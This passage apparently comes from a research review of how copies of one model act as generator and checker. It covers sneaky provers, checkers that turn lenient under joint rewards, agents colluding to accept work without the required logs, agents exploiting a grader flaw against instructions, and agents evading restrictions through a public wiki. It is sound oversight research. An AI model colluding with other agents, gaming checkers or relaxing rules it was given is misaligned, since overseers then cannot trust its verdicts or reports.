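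Researchers also disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that shared starting weights are necessary. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, which the teacher's prompt adds and the student learns to add itself. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, so the trait should rarely transfer between them.

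Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher's preferences can pass to a different model, though usually more weakly. They trained small Pythia models on numbers generated by a teacher and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In a second family of models the gap was smaller, with increases of 9.6 points for same-model pairs and 2.5 for different-model pairs. When students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its numbers, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Using two different models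 therefore makes transfer much weaker in some settings but doesn't reliably prevent it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that subliminal learning weakens or disappears when the system prompt in testing differs from the one in training. A generator and a checker have different system prompts, so some of what training teaches one role may stay with that role.

### Judges that favour their own work

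Models tend to favour their own output even before any joint training. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) shows that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models with better-than-chance accuracy, and that they rated their own more highly. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own text, their preference for it changed roughly in proportion.

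A judge's preference for its own answer is harmless if that answer is better. Later experiments therefore used reading-comprehension questions with known answers. Each judge chose between its own answer and another model's, exactly one of which was right, and the researchers counted how often it picked its own wrong answer. They then tried two kinds of rewording.

The first replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. Judges then chose their own wrong answers less often, and overall accuracy rose for six of nine models. The edits changed verdicts much less when a judge compared answers by two other models, so the effect probably came mainly from judges no longer recognising their own style, rather than from the edits making the answers worse.

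In the second kind of rewording, the judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The researchers expected this to remove the last stylistic clues and reduce the bias further, but judges chose their own wrong answers more often. With no difference in style to go by, they apparently picked the answer they agreed with. Style still mattered for the strongest models, which often switched to the competitor's correct choice when it came with an explanation they had written themselves.

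Rewording an answer can therefore hide who wrote it, but it doesn't remove a belief that the generator and checker share. If both roles accept the same false lemma, a paraphrase of the proof still contains it. The judges in these experiments compared two answers. A checker that approves or rejects a single proof may show less of the bias, since it has no rival answer to reject.

### Errors in common

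A checker's usefulness depends on how often it misses the particular errors its generator makes. Suppose the generator and the checker would each get 10% of problems wrong when solving them alone, and the checker approves any answer that matches its own. If their errors are independent, at most 1% of all answers will be errors that the checker approves. That figure rises to 10% if they make exactly the same errors.

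Goel and colleagues measured this kind of overlap across many language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. For example, two models that each get 90% of true-or-false questions right would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 95% of the time, that is 13 percentage points above 82%, out of a possible 18, for a score of about 0.72. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for how capable those models were, and that errors became more alike as models became more capable.

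Two copies of one model are as similar as two models can be, though different prompts and random sampling keep their errors from matching perfectly. The trend among capable models also weakens the case for replacing the checker with a different model. That model would not receive the generator's updates, but it might still miss many of the same errors.

### Copies that turn against each other

Agents that share weights don't always take the same side. In a study published in September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A program graded their proofs, and the instructions forbade cheating. After the group had solved 37 problems, one agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for the other 34.

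Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw despite the instructions, and another 5% refused at first but gave in later. A further 24% refused and objected by warning other agents, filing complaints or stopping work in protest. The remaining 62% never noticed. More agents therefore opposed the cheating than joined in, by 24% to 14%. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the same behaviour appeared in independent runs.

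The agents had the same weights, but each had its own persona and had read different things on the message boards. They also competed for rewards, because a problem closed to everyone else once one agent's proof passed. Those who gave in cited this pressure, and some concluded that nobody was enforcing the rules. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also suggests that circumstances matter. In its experiment, identical pricing agents raised prices 22% above the competitive level, but the increase was only 10% when agents differed in patience and 7% when they had access to different data.

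The DeepMind agents weren't trained on the outcome, so their objections show only how copies behave before a joint reward has shaped them. If a trainer had scored the whole group by the number of accepted proofs, attempts with more cheating would have earned higher scores, and updates would have made objecting less likely. A joint reward could therefore remove the disagreement between copies that would otherwise help an overseer.

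A second case from 2026 involved more cooperation and less dissent. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes how agents on a web research task exchanged messages through a little-known German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the web. Clark puts the total at about 18,000 posts, in which agents asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that this went on for roughly two months. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, but that doesn't establish that they all ran on one model. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more such sites. It is even less certain that the agents on those sites shared a model.

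The wiki is therefore poor evidence about shared weights. It does fit the earlier point that agents gain nothing by concealing their messages when no overseer reads them, since these agents posted readable text on a public page.

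## What happens to a checker trained on the generator's reward?

A generator and a checker trained together can reach high accuracy even if the checker hasn't learned to check. The generator may reveal the answer through a habit of wording, and the checker may learn to rely on that habit instead of evaluating the argument. Researchers demonstrated this in 2021 with networks far smaller than a language model. Later experiments showed other ways a checker can stop looking for errors while the pair's results improve.

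### Proofs and tells

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, trained pairs of small networks to answer yes-or-no questions. The generator, which they call the prover, sees the question x and sends a message z. The checker, which they call the verifier, reads the message and sees at most part of the question. It then gives a probability for each answer. The checker's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is:

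L_checker = E[ −log p(y | x, z) ]

Here y is the correct answer and p is the probability that the checker gives it. The generator's loss has the same form with a different target:

L_generator = E[ −log p(y′ | x, z) ]

The generator's target y′ is always "yes", regardless of the correct answer. When the correct answer is "yes", the two losses are equal and the roles cooperate. When it is "no", the generator can lower its loss only by misleading the checker. For comparison, Anil and colleagues also trained fully cooperative pairs, in which y′ always equals the correct answer y, so both roles have the same loss. This amounts to a joint reward for the checker being right.

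The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the question is a single bit, 0 or 1, and the checker sees only the generator's message, which is one of 16 tokens. The generator cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1, but it can send any other token in either case. Token 1 therefore proves that the bit is 1, and no other token does. In the second task, the question is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the checker must decide the plus sign's colour. The checker can look at only part of the grid, and the generator's message suggests where to look.

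A cooperative generator and checker can solve both tasks without any proof. In the first, the generator could send token 7 when the bit is 1 and token 12 when it is 0. In the second, it could point to the left side for one colour and the right side for the other. A checker that relied on these conventions would be right every time with this partner. Anil and colleagues call such a feature the prover's "tell", because it goes along with the correct answer without being evidence for it. The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy, because a cooperative generator gains nothing by using the tell falsely.

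To expose it, the researchers froze each checker's weights and optimised against the checker in two ways. They kept training the generator to make the frozen checker output yes, and they adjusted the messages directly with a numerical optimiser. The checker from the adversarial game scored 0.99 when the numerical optimiser was used on the plus-sign task and 1.0 in the other three tests. The cooperative checker scored 0.0 in all four.

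The paper calls these scores both precision and specificity. Specificity, the share of "no" cases that the checker gets right, fits the numbers. Precision, the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct, can't be quite right, because the same checkers had a recall of 1.0. They said yes in every case where yes was correct, so some of their "yes" verdicts were correct. Read as specificity, the cooperative checker's score means that it could be persuaded to say yes in every case where the answer was no.

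The cooperative pair's reward depended on the correct answers, so the generator and checker earned nothing for false approvals. Training with an answer key in this way removes the reward for deception, but it doesn't teach a checker to resist deception. The pair's checker was worthless as a safeguard because it had never trained with a generator that gained from false approvals.

Opposed incentives don't guarantee a good checker either. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game that differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the question is revealed. Only two guarantee that, at equilibrium, the checker accepts valid proofs and can't be fooled. In both, the checker commits before the generator does and before seeing the question. If the generator commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information. If both commit at once, the pair can also reach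 an equilibrium in which the checker ignores the generator. The experiments used this simultaneous version and still reached good solutions, but the tasks were simple enough that a sound rule was easy to find.

The freeze-and-optimise test can show that a checker is exploitable, but a checker that passes may still accept false proofs that the optimiser failed to find.

### One generator in two roles

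Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. One model played two generator roles with opposite goals, using the same weights but different prompts. The helpful role was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the checker, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The checker was a separate, much smaller model. In the main runs, its pretraining used about a thousandth of the generator's compute.

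In each round of training, the researchers first trained a fresh checker to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier rounds and known answers. They then trained the generator against that checker by reinforcement learning. They never rewarded the checker for approving a solution.

Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful role, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained attackers that played only the sneaky role. These attackers also took longer to succeed against later checkers. Larger checkers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a checker with a hundredth of the generator's compute. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the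 helpful role's work more accurately in later rounds.

However, a checker as large as the generator did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they also suspect that a generator that closely resembles its checker can anticipate the checker's mistakes. If so, the problem should be worst when one model plays both roles.

In an appendix, the researchers trained a very small model, a discriminator, to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky role had written a solution. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. By the end of the first round, the AUC was close to 1. In the last round it stayed near 0.5, so the small model could no longer tell the two roles' solutions apart.

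The result depended on the reward. The reward that worked best gave −1 to any solution the checker scored below the batch average, correct or not, so both roles had to be convincing first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. It gave a fixed penalty to correct solutions from the sneaky role and incorrect solutions from the helpful role, and gave every other solution the checker's score. Under that reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training, and the sneaky role did not consistently need longer to succeed in later rounds. The researchers attribute this to the two roles quickly settling into different styles.

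If helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, a checker can learn to judge them by style instead of correctness. Suppose that 95% of helpful solutions are correct and 95% of sneaky ones are wrong. A checker that only recognises which role wrote a solution will be right 95% of the time without checking the mathematics, but it will also approve a wrong solution written in the helpful style. Kirchner and colleagues think the checker learns little about correctness from solutions this easy to tell apart, which would explain why robustness stalled.

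Another experiment removed the roles and rewarded the generator only for the checker's score. In each round, training continued until fewer than 20% of the generator's solutions were correct. The checker's weights stayed fixed during this training. A rise in false approvals therefore doesn't by itself show that a checker has become more lenient, because the generator may have learned to make errors that the checker misses.

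Training the helpful role to write convincing solutions left it less accurate than a generator trained for correctness alone. The decoupled game described earlier tries to avoid this by giving the explaining to a separate role. The other systems below, from 2025 and 2026, use newer models and mostly train the checker by reinforcement learning as well. They have no sneaky role, so their checkers never check solutions from a generator that is rewarded for wrong answers.

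### A checker that looks for unfinished answers

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on language models trained with a true joint reward. It reports 36 training runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The runs covered three arrangements of roles and two tasks, mathematics and programming, each with a shared policy and with separate policies. The separate policies were adapters on the same frozen base model. Every role received a reward of 1 if the final answer matched an answer key or passed a set of hidden tests, and 0 otherwise.

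In one of the three arrangements, a generator answers and a checker returns a verdict with comments. Unless the verdict is "correct", the answer goes back to the generator, which gets up to three attempts in mathematics. Each attempt is cut off at 5,120 tokens.

With separate policies, training raised this pair's accuracy in mathematics from 11.3% to 39.5% for the smallest model, from 28.7% to 57.6% for the middle one and from 48.2% to 75.2% for the largest. To find out what the roles had learned, Zeng and colleagues graded the generator's first attempts on 1,412 problems and recorded the checker's first verdict on each. These are the counts before training and at the last checkpoint examined:

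| Model and training | Unfinished wrong answers sent back | Finished wrong answers rejected | Finished correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, untrained | 2 of 7 | 114 of 1,259 | 10 of 146 |
| 0.6B, separate policies | 1,257 of 1,257 | 3 of 16 | 12 of 120 |
| 0.6B, shared policy | 983 of 1,007 | 2 of 162 | 1 of 235 |
| 1.7B, untrained | 0 of 49 | 22 of 987 | 0 of 376 |
| 1.7B, separate policies | 683 of 756 | 2 of 99 | 0 of 550 |
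| 1.7B, shared policy | 686 of 714 | 12 of 145 | 29 of 544 |
| 4B, untrained | 52 of 52 | 464 of 692 | 137 of 668 |
| 4B, separate policies | 837 of 837 | 1 of 11 | 5 of 548 |
| 4B, shared policy | 370 of 373 | 115 of 200 | 474 of 836 |

The trained checkers rejected at least 90% of unfinished wrong answers. In five of the six trained pairs, they also accepted more than 80% of finished wrong answers, and usually more than 90%. The exception was the largest model with a shared policy. Its checker rejected 58% of finished wrong answers but also 57% of finished correct ones, so its verdict barely depended on whether a finished answer was right. Before training, the same model had rejected 67% of the wrong ones and only 21% of the correct ones.

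Training didn't make the checkers steadily more lenient. With separate policies, the 1.7B checker rejected 2% of finished wrong answers before training, 29% at step 160, 15% at step 260 and 2% at step 370. The generator was finishing fewer wrong answers by the later steps, and those that remained may have been harder to spot, which could explain some of the fall.

The reward gave the checker little reason to look for errors in finished answers. Before training, the largest model's loop of checking and revising corrected 41 finished wrong answers but made 37 correct ones wrong, so the checker's strictness gained almost nothing. After the models were trained with separate policies, replacing the checker with a rule that rejects every answer changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points for all three models. Approving a wrong answer earned no reward under the answer key, but rejecting it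 wouldn't have earned any either if the generator couldn't fix the mistake.

An overseer who looked only at approvals would have seen an improvement. Of the finished answers that the largest model's checker approved, 70% were correct before training and 98% (543 of 553) were correct after training with separate policies. The approvals became more reliable because the generator's finished answers did. A checker that mostly checks whether an answer has an ending would probably do badly if it were frozen and a generator were optimised against it, though Zeng and colleagues didn't run that test.

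### Is this a convention?

The generator changed as much as the checker. With separate policies, the largest model left 4% of its first attempts unfinished before training and 60% near its peak accuracy. Over the same period, the share of its finished first attempts that were correct rose from 49% to 98%. It had learned to finish mainly when it was likely to be right, and otherwise to keep working until it ran out of space.

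A model trained alone receives almost no reward for an answer that is cut off. In the pair, an unfinished first attempt received the same reward as the final answer, and for the largest model 60% of unfinished attempts led to a correct final answer. The joint reward therefore favored leaving a doubtful answer unfinished over committing to it.

One could interpret this as a convention in which an unfinished answer means "not sure yet" and the checker responds by allowing another attempt. Zeng and colleagues call the behaviour a joint strategy but don't claim that the roles signal to each other.

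Some of the paper's tests count against the interpretation. One replaced the trained checker with a fixed rule that continued every answer that was cut off. The largest model then scored 74.9% instead of 75.2%, and the middle one 60.4% instead of 57.6%. An arbitrary convention would normally fail with an untrained partner. Asking for more is also the obvious response to a cut-off answer, not an arbitrary one, since an answer without a conclusion usually earns nothing. Much of the benefit also came from having more room to write. A model trained alone and allowed one answer of 15,360 tokens, the same total as three attempts, reached 76.3% at the largest size.

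In the smallest model, the checker helped by solving problems itself rather than by checking the generator's work. Without the checker's comments, the fixed rule scored 34.3%, compared with 39.5% for the trained pair. The generator recovered from a wrong first attempt on 408 problems, and on 344 of them the checker had stated the correct answer before the generator did. This is harmless when an answer key decides the reward, but if the checker's approval were the safeguard, the checker would be approving answers it had supplied itself.

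On mathematics tasks, the joint strategy did best with separate policies. With a shared policy, it peaked at 29.5%, 50.5% and 65.8% for the three model sizes, between 7 and 10 points lower. On programming tasks, separate policies were clearly better only for the two smaller models. If sharing weights always made it easier for roles to coordinate, the shared policy should have done better on mathematics. Each configuration was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be noise.

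### Which role moves the shared weights?

The shared policy progressed more slowly partly because the trainer averages the loss over each output's own tokens, so a short verdict counts as much as a long solution. In the 1.7B mathematics run with a shared policy, the checker wrote about 1,080 tokens per output and the generator about 3,331, so each checker token had roughly three times the weight of a generator token.

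Zeng and colleagues measured the gradient that each role contributed over a training step. In this run, the checker accounted for 79% to 95% of the summed gradient lengths, compared with 50% if the roles had contributed equally. In terms of s_G and s_C from the previous section, the checker's gradient was 4 to 17 times as long as the generator's. In a programming run where the two roles' outputs were closer in length, the checker's share was 52% to 62%.

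This imbalance also arose without shared weights, in an arrangement where three generators answer independently and a fourth role, the aggregator, combines their answers. With separate policies, the aggregator had a similarly large share of the gradient, but its gradient moved only its own adapter. With a shared policy, it also moved the weights the generators used, and the generators learned slowly.

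The researchers tested this explanation on the 1.7B model in the same arrangement by giving longer outputs more weight. The shared policy then needed 136 steps to make 90% of the gain, down from 281, while separate policies had needed 109. The faster run was less stable, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 49.2% to 34.7% by step 300.

The imbalance could matter more if the reward favours approval. If most of each update comes from the checker's verdicts, a shared policy might learn to approve answers well before it learns to write better ones. Zeng and colleagues never rewarded false approvals, so their runs don't test this.

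### Training on the model's own verdicts

Dash and colleagues tested a reward for approval by training a model on its own verdicts, an approach often called self-rewarding training. The model collapsed into always saying yes, as described earlier.

Their formula for the reward shows why this collapse is hard to escape. Let S be the share of requirements that a response really meets. Let p be the probability that the checker recognises a requirement as met when it is, and q the probability that it notices one that isn't. The expected reward is then:

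(1 − q) + (p + q − 1) S

Suppose the checker always passes a requirement that is met (p = 1) and rejects an unmet one 80% of the time (q = 0.8). A response that meets half the requirements earns 0.6 on average, and one that meets all of them earns 1, so the generator gains by improving. If the checker becomes more lenient until q is 0, both responses earn 1, the maximum, and the reward no longer pushes the generator to write better responses or the checker to recover. Longer checklists don't help, because averaging over many requirements reduces only random error, and a checker that says yes to everything makes the same mistake on every unmet requirement.

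Dash and colleagues also point out that a checker can look accurate on a fixed set of examples, which is the usual test, and still be too lenient with what the current generator writes. The checker has the same weights as the generator, and may be too confident in judging the responses that the generator produces most easily.

Dash and colleagues added two safeguards. The first continues to train the checker on examples with known labels and on examples replayed from earlier in training. The second penalises the checker for answering yes to everything, using checklists that a response is known to fail. They report less inflation of the reward with these safeguards. Both give the checker outside information about which verdicts are right, which a model trained only on its own verdicts lacks.

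### Checkers paid for being right

Most systems that train a generator and a checker together avoid the problem by rewarding the checker for accuracy. *RL Tango* (2025) uses separate models for the two roles and trains them in turn. The checker marks every step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict. It earns reward when that verdict matches the answer key, and a smaller reward for following the required format. The generator earns reward for a correct final answer and for each step that the checker marks as correct.

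This checker made the opposite mistake and quickly learned to reject everything, because most solutions early in training were incorrect. If 80% of solutions are wrong, a checker that rejects them all is right 80% of the time. The researchers corrected this by weighting verdicts on correct and incorrect solutions differently, each in inverse proportion to the square root of how common that type of solution was. When 80% of solutions are wrong, a verdict on a correct solution counts twice as much as a verdict on an incorrect one. After the change, the checker learned to find faulty steps without being trained on labelled steps, and it outperformed other checkers of its size on a benchmark for locating errors.

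Once most solutions are correct, a checker can likewise score well by approving everything unread, much as in the earlier spot-check example. The weights in *RL Tango* guard against both errors by adjusting to whichever kind of solution is rarer.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) uses one model for both roles but gives each role a separate objective. Rewarding the model only for checking made it about as accurate at solving problems as training it directly on solving them. Improvement in one role can therefore carry over to the other through the shared weights, without a joint reward.

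The simplest way to prevent a checker from drifting is to stop training it. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trains a checker first and then freezes it. The generator revises its answers using the checker's comments and earns reward only if its final answer matches the answer key. Final accuracy rose by 33% in relative terms, and the accuracy of first attempts, before any comments from the checker, rose by about 30%. A generator could still learn to exploit a frozen checker if the reward depended on the checker's verdict, as the generators in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment did. Here the reward depends on the answer key instead, so the generator gains nothing by exploiting the checker.

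## Can copies of one model stop checking each other without further training?

A checker's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen, because a language model also responds to whatever is in its prompt. Agents that work together for a long time usually keep a record of what they did and how it turned out. If the record shows that approving a partner's work earns reward, two copies of a model may stop checking each other within one long interaction.

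### A game in which the evidence cannot arrive

Luo and colleagues studied this in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had introduced earlier in 2026. Two agents share one policy and play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent first acts as a generator, using software tools to solve its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code meets its specification. It then acts as a checker and reviews its partner's work. The agents exchange messages over five rounds, and then each accepts or rejects the other's work.

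Under the rule, an agent may accept only after it has received its partner's complete log, which records every tool call. In one condition the agents can send their logs. In the constrained condition each message is limited to 200 characters, so an agent can send only about 1,000 characters in total, while a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. An agent that follows the rule must then reject.

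After the verdicts, both agents see the same joint reward, which is 10 points for each of the two verdicts that correctly judged the work. They also read a review of which verdicts were right. Each agent then writes a private note on why the episode received that reward, and keeps it in memory with everything else. Agents are instructed to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". The reward appears only as text in the prompt, and nothing updates the weights.

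An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept without the log. Luo and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3.6-27B through ten task sequences in the constrained condition, and 65 of the 100 episodes were collusive. No agent accepted in the first episode of any sequence. The last four episodes of each sequence make 40 in total, and 39 of those were collusive.

### From a rejection to a relaxed rule

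In the second episode of one sequence, an agent rejected its partner's work because the log hadn't arrived. The work was correct, so the agent learned in the review that its verdict was wrong. In its private note, the agent decided to accept future work if the partner's answer matched its own findings, "rather than demanding the raw log which is impossible to transmit". In the third episode, the log was missing again. The agent accepted the work, explaining that earlier rejections had counted as wrong.

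Most of the agents followed the same path. The review contradicted 91% of their rejections, and after 78% of those contradictions the agent wrote a note that relaxed the rule. Agents accepted in the next episode 72% of the time after writing such a note, compared with 9% of the time without one. After an acceptance earned reward, the agent accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. More than half of the agents had accepted without the log by the third episode, and all had by the sixth.

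These figures show that the notes predict the verdicts, but the notes may not cause them, because an agent already swayed by the feedback might be recording its new view.

The behaviour also occurs in models other than Qwen. Luo and colleagues scored the published runs of ten models from the original study on the same sequences. The share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82% of episodes.

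### Why accurate feedback favours acceptance

If the log is missing and the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting earns an average of 10p points from this verdict and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). Accepting earns more whenever p is above one half. The Qwen agents solved 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3.

Unlike in the spot-check example, the overseer here knows the truth and reports it accurately. The agents still gain by breaking the rule, because the reward depends only on whether a verdict was right, even if the agent had no grounds for it.

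An obvious remedy is an extra penalty k for accepting faulty work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong rejection −1, and let a wrong acceptance earn −(1 + k). The average rewards are then:

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + k)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting without evidence pays more when 2p exceeds (1 − p)(2 + k), which is the same as:

p > (2 + k) / (4 + k)

With no penalty, the threshold is one half, as before. At p = 0.87, rejection has the higher expected reward only when k exceeds about 11. To favor rejection, k must exceed 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99.

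More capable partners make the problem worse because they are right more often, so an agent that follows the rule more often gets feedback that it was wrong. Whoever sets the penalty also needs to know p, which differs between tasks and changes as the agents learn. A huge penalty that applies only to rare errors also makes the reward very noisy.

The formula explains the direction of the drift better than its size. All ten models from the original study solved between 82% and 92% of their tasks, far above the threshold of one half, but their accuracy doesn't explain why some colluded more than others. For example, Gemma 4 31B was slightly more accurate than Gemini 3.7 Flash but colluded about a sixth as often.

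### What memory keeps in place

The payoff also doesn't explain what agents do once it has gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, let pairs of agents play a version of the game with two rounds of messages until both had accepted in two episodes. Cahyono then saved the whole record and resumed it with one thing changed. The study used 15 saved records for each of three models. These are the shares of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

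| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
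| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of the 150 episodes run per model. So the reward starts the behaviour, and the agents' record of it can then keep it going. Deleting the private notes made little difference, so past messages and verdicts can sustain the habit without them. The agents' notes in Luo and colleagues' study may still mark the point at which an agent gives in.

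The penalty rows are hard to explain by payoffs alone. When each acceptance without the log loses 10 points, accepting without it earns 10p − 10, which is never above zero, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is never below zero. Rejecting was therefore at least as good no matter how accurate the partner was. However, the agents had only four episodes to notice this, and the review they were shown still marked accepting correct work as the right verdict.

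Sharing weights seems to matter little in this game. Cahyono also started pairs with empty memories and counted how many reached two joint acceptances within five episodes. Pairs from one model did so in 21 of 45 runs (47%), and pairs from two different models did so in 38 of 90 (42%). When a fresh agent from another model replaced one member of a colluding pair and the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. Each agent learns from the same feedback that acceptance is rewarded, so its partner doesn't need to be the same model.

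### Shared context before and beyond this game

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) saw a milder version of the problem in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They had GPT-3.5 play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The author revised each essay five times using the judge's comments and scores. The judge rated the revised essays much higher than human graders did, and the human scores fell in the last round.

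A second judge with the same weights saw each essay without the history of comments and revisions. Its scores stayed close to the human scores, so the first judge's inflated scores came mainly from the shared history. The gap between judge and humans also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of that history. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues suspected that the two roles were misreading the grading criteria in the same way. The judge earned nothing for high scores, so its scores became inflated without a joint reward.

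Later work gives mixed support to the idea that a checker should start with a clean context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action more favourably when the prompt presents it as their own, and that the effect is strongest for actions they have just produced. But Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and found that the model that wrote this material reviewed it about as well in the original conversation as in a new one, scoring 27.1% and 28.6% respectively on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Song could not confirm that the records of these same-model reviews were unedited model output, so this is weak evidence.

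A clean context also does not remove bias in the weights. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested model judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed criterion when the output was their own. Most judges showed the bias on programming tests, but on a test of following instructions it was statistically clear for only two of twelve.

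Drift through memory doesn't require a partner. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found that models reflecting on their scores learned to game tasks without any change to their weights, and that more capable models did so more often. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had single agents play ten word games in a row with the solution accessible. Three of the five models they considered cheated, often only after several games, and once they had cheated they almost always did so again.

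Another model's record can also lead an agent to drift from its goal. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models kept to an assigned goal under pressure when they started the task themselves, but many abandoned it when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

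Deleting all memory ended collusion in Cahyono's experiments, but agents on long projects need their memory. Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to follow the rule with its memory intact. They trained an adapter on Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO, using 192 interactions of six episodes each, both with and without the limit that stops the log from arriving. The agents saw the same rewards and reviews in their prompts as before, and only the score used to update the weights was new.

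That score depends on whether the log arrived, which a program checks by comparing texts. If the log arrived, a right verdict scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If it didn't, rejecting scores 0 and accepting −1, whether or not the work was correct. Without the log, rejecting is therefore better at every value of p, and the trainer has no penalty to tune. Rejecting everything still isn't the best strategy, because a right verdict based on the log scores higher than a rejection without it.

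The method also scores each of a model's actions separately. Suppose the trainer runs a task sequence four times. Three attempts contain one unsupported acceptance each, and the fourth contains two. If each attempt gets a single score, the first three are above average, and GRPO reinforces every action in them, including the unsupported acceptance. Luo and colleagues instead compared each verdict with the same agent's verdict in the same episode of the other attempts. An unsupported acceptance then counts against the agent whenever another attempt got that verdict right. A message gets the average of the two agents' verdict scores, and a private note gets the score of its writer's next verdict.

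Because the two roles share weights, the agents' work on their own tasks needed separate credit. Each step of that work earned 1 if the agent's final answer was correct and −1 otherwise. After four updates, a model trained with this task credit colluded in 8.3% of episodes in six-episode games and solved 86.7% of its tasks. A model trained without it colluded in 25.0% of episodes and solved 80.8% of its tasks. The untrained model colluded in 43.3% and solved 85.8%. It makes sense that task credit protects task performance, but Luo and colleagues don't explain why it also reduced collusion. With one training run per version, some of the difference in collusion could be chance.

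After all twelve updates, collusion in the ten-episode game had fallen from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. The model had trained only on six-episode games, but it colluded in one of the 40 episodes that came after the sixth. Collusion also stayed below 2% when Luo and colleagues reworded the rule, halved the message limit or doubled it.

The trained agents faced the same pressure but usually kept rejecting. The review contradicted 86% of their rejections, but they relaxed the rule in 32% of the notes that followed and accepted after only 9% of those notes. In the single collusive episode, an agent had rejected for seven episodes before writing that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents rejected again in the next episode.

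Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. So the trained agent's low rate doesn't depend on its partner also following the rule.

These results cover one environment and ten held-out task sequences, and the method needs a rule whose evidence a program can check. The agents improved more at demanding evidence than at judging it. Across both conditions, they rejected 25.0% of faulty work before training and 70.4% after. Most of that gain came from the constrained condition, where the trained agents rejected nearly everything. The reported rates imply that when the agents could send their logs, the untrained model accepted 18 of 26 faulty answers and the trained model accepted 15 of 28.

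### Lenient checking in the open

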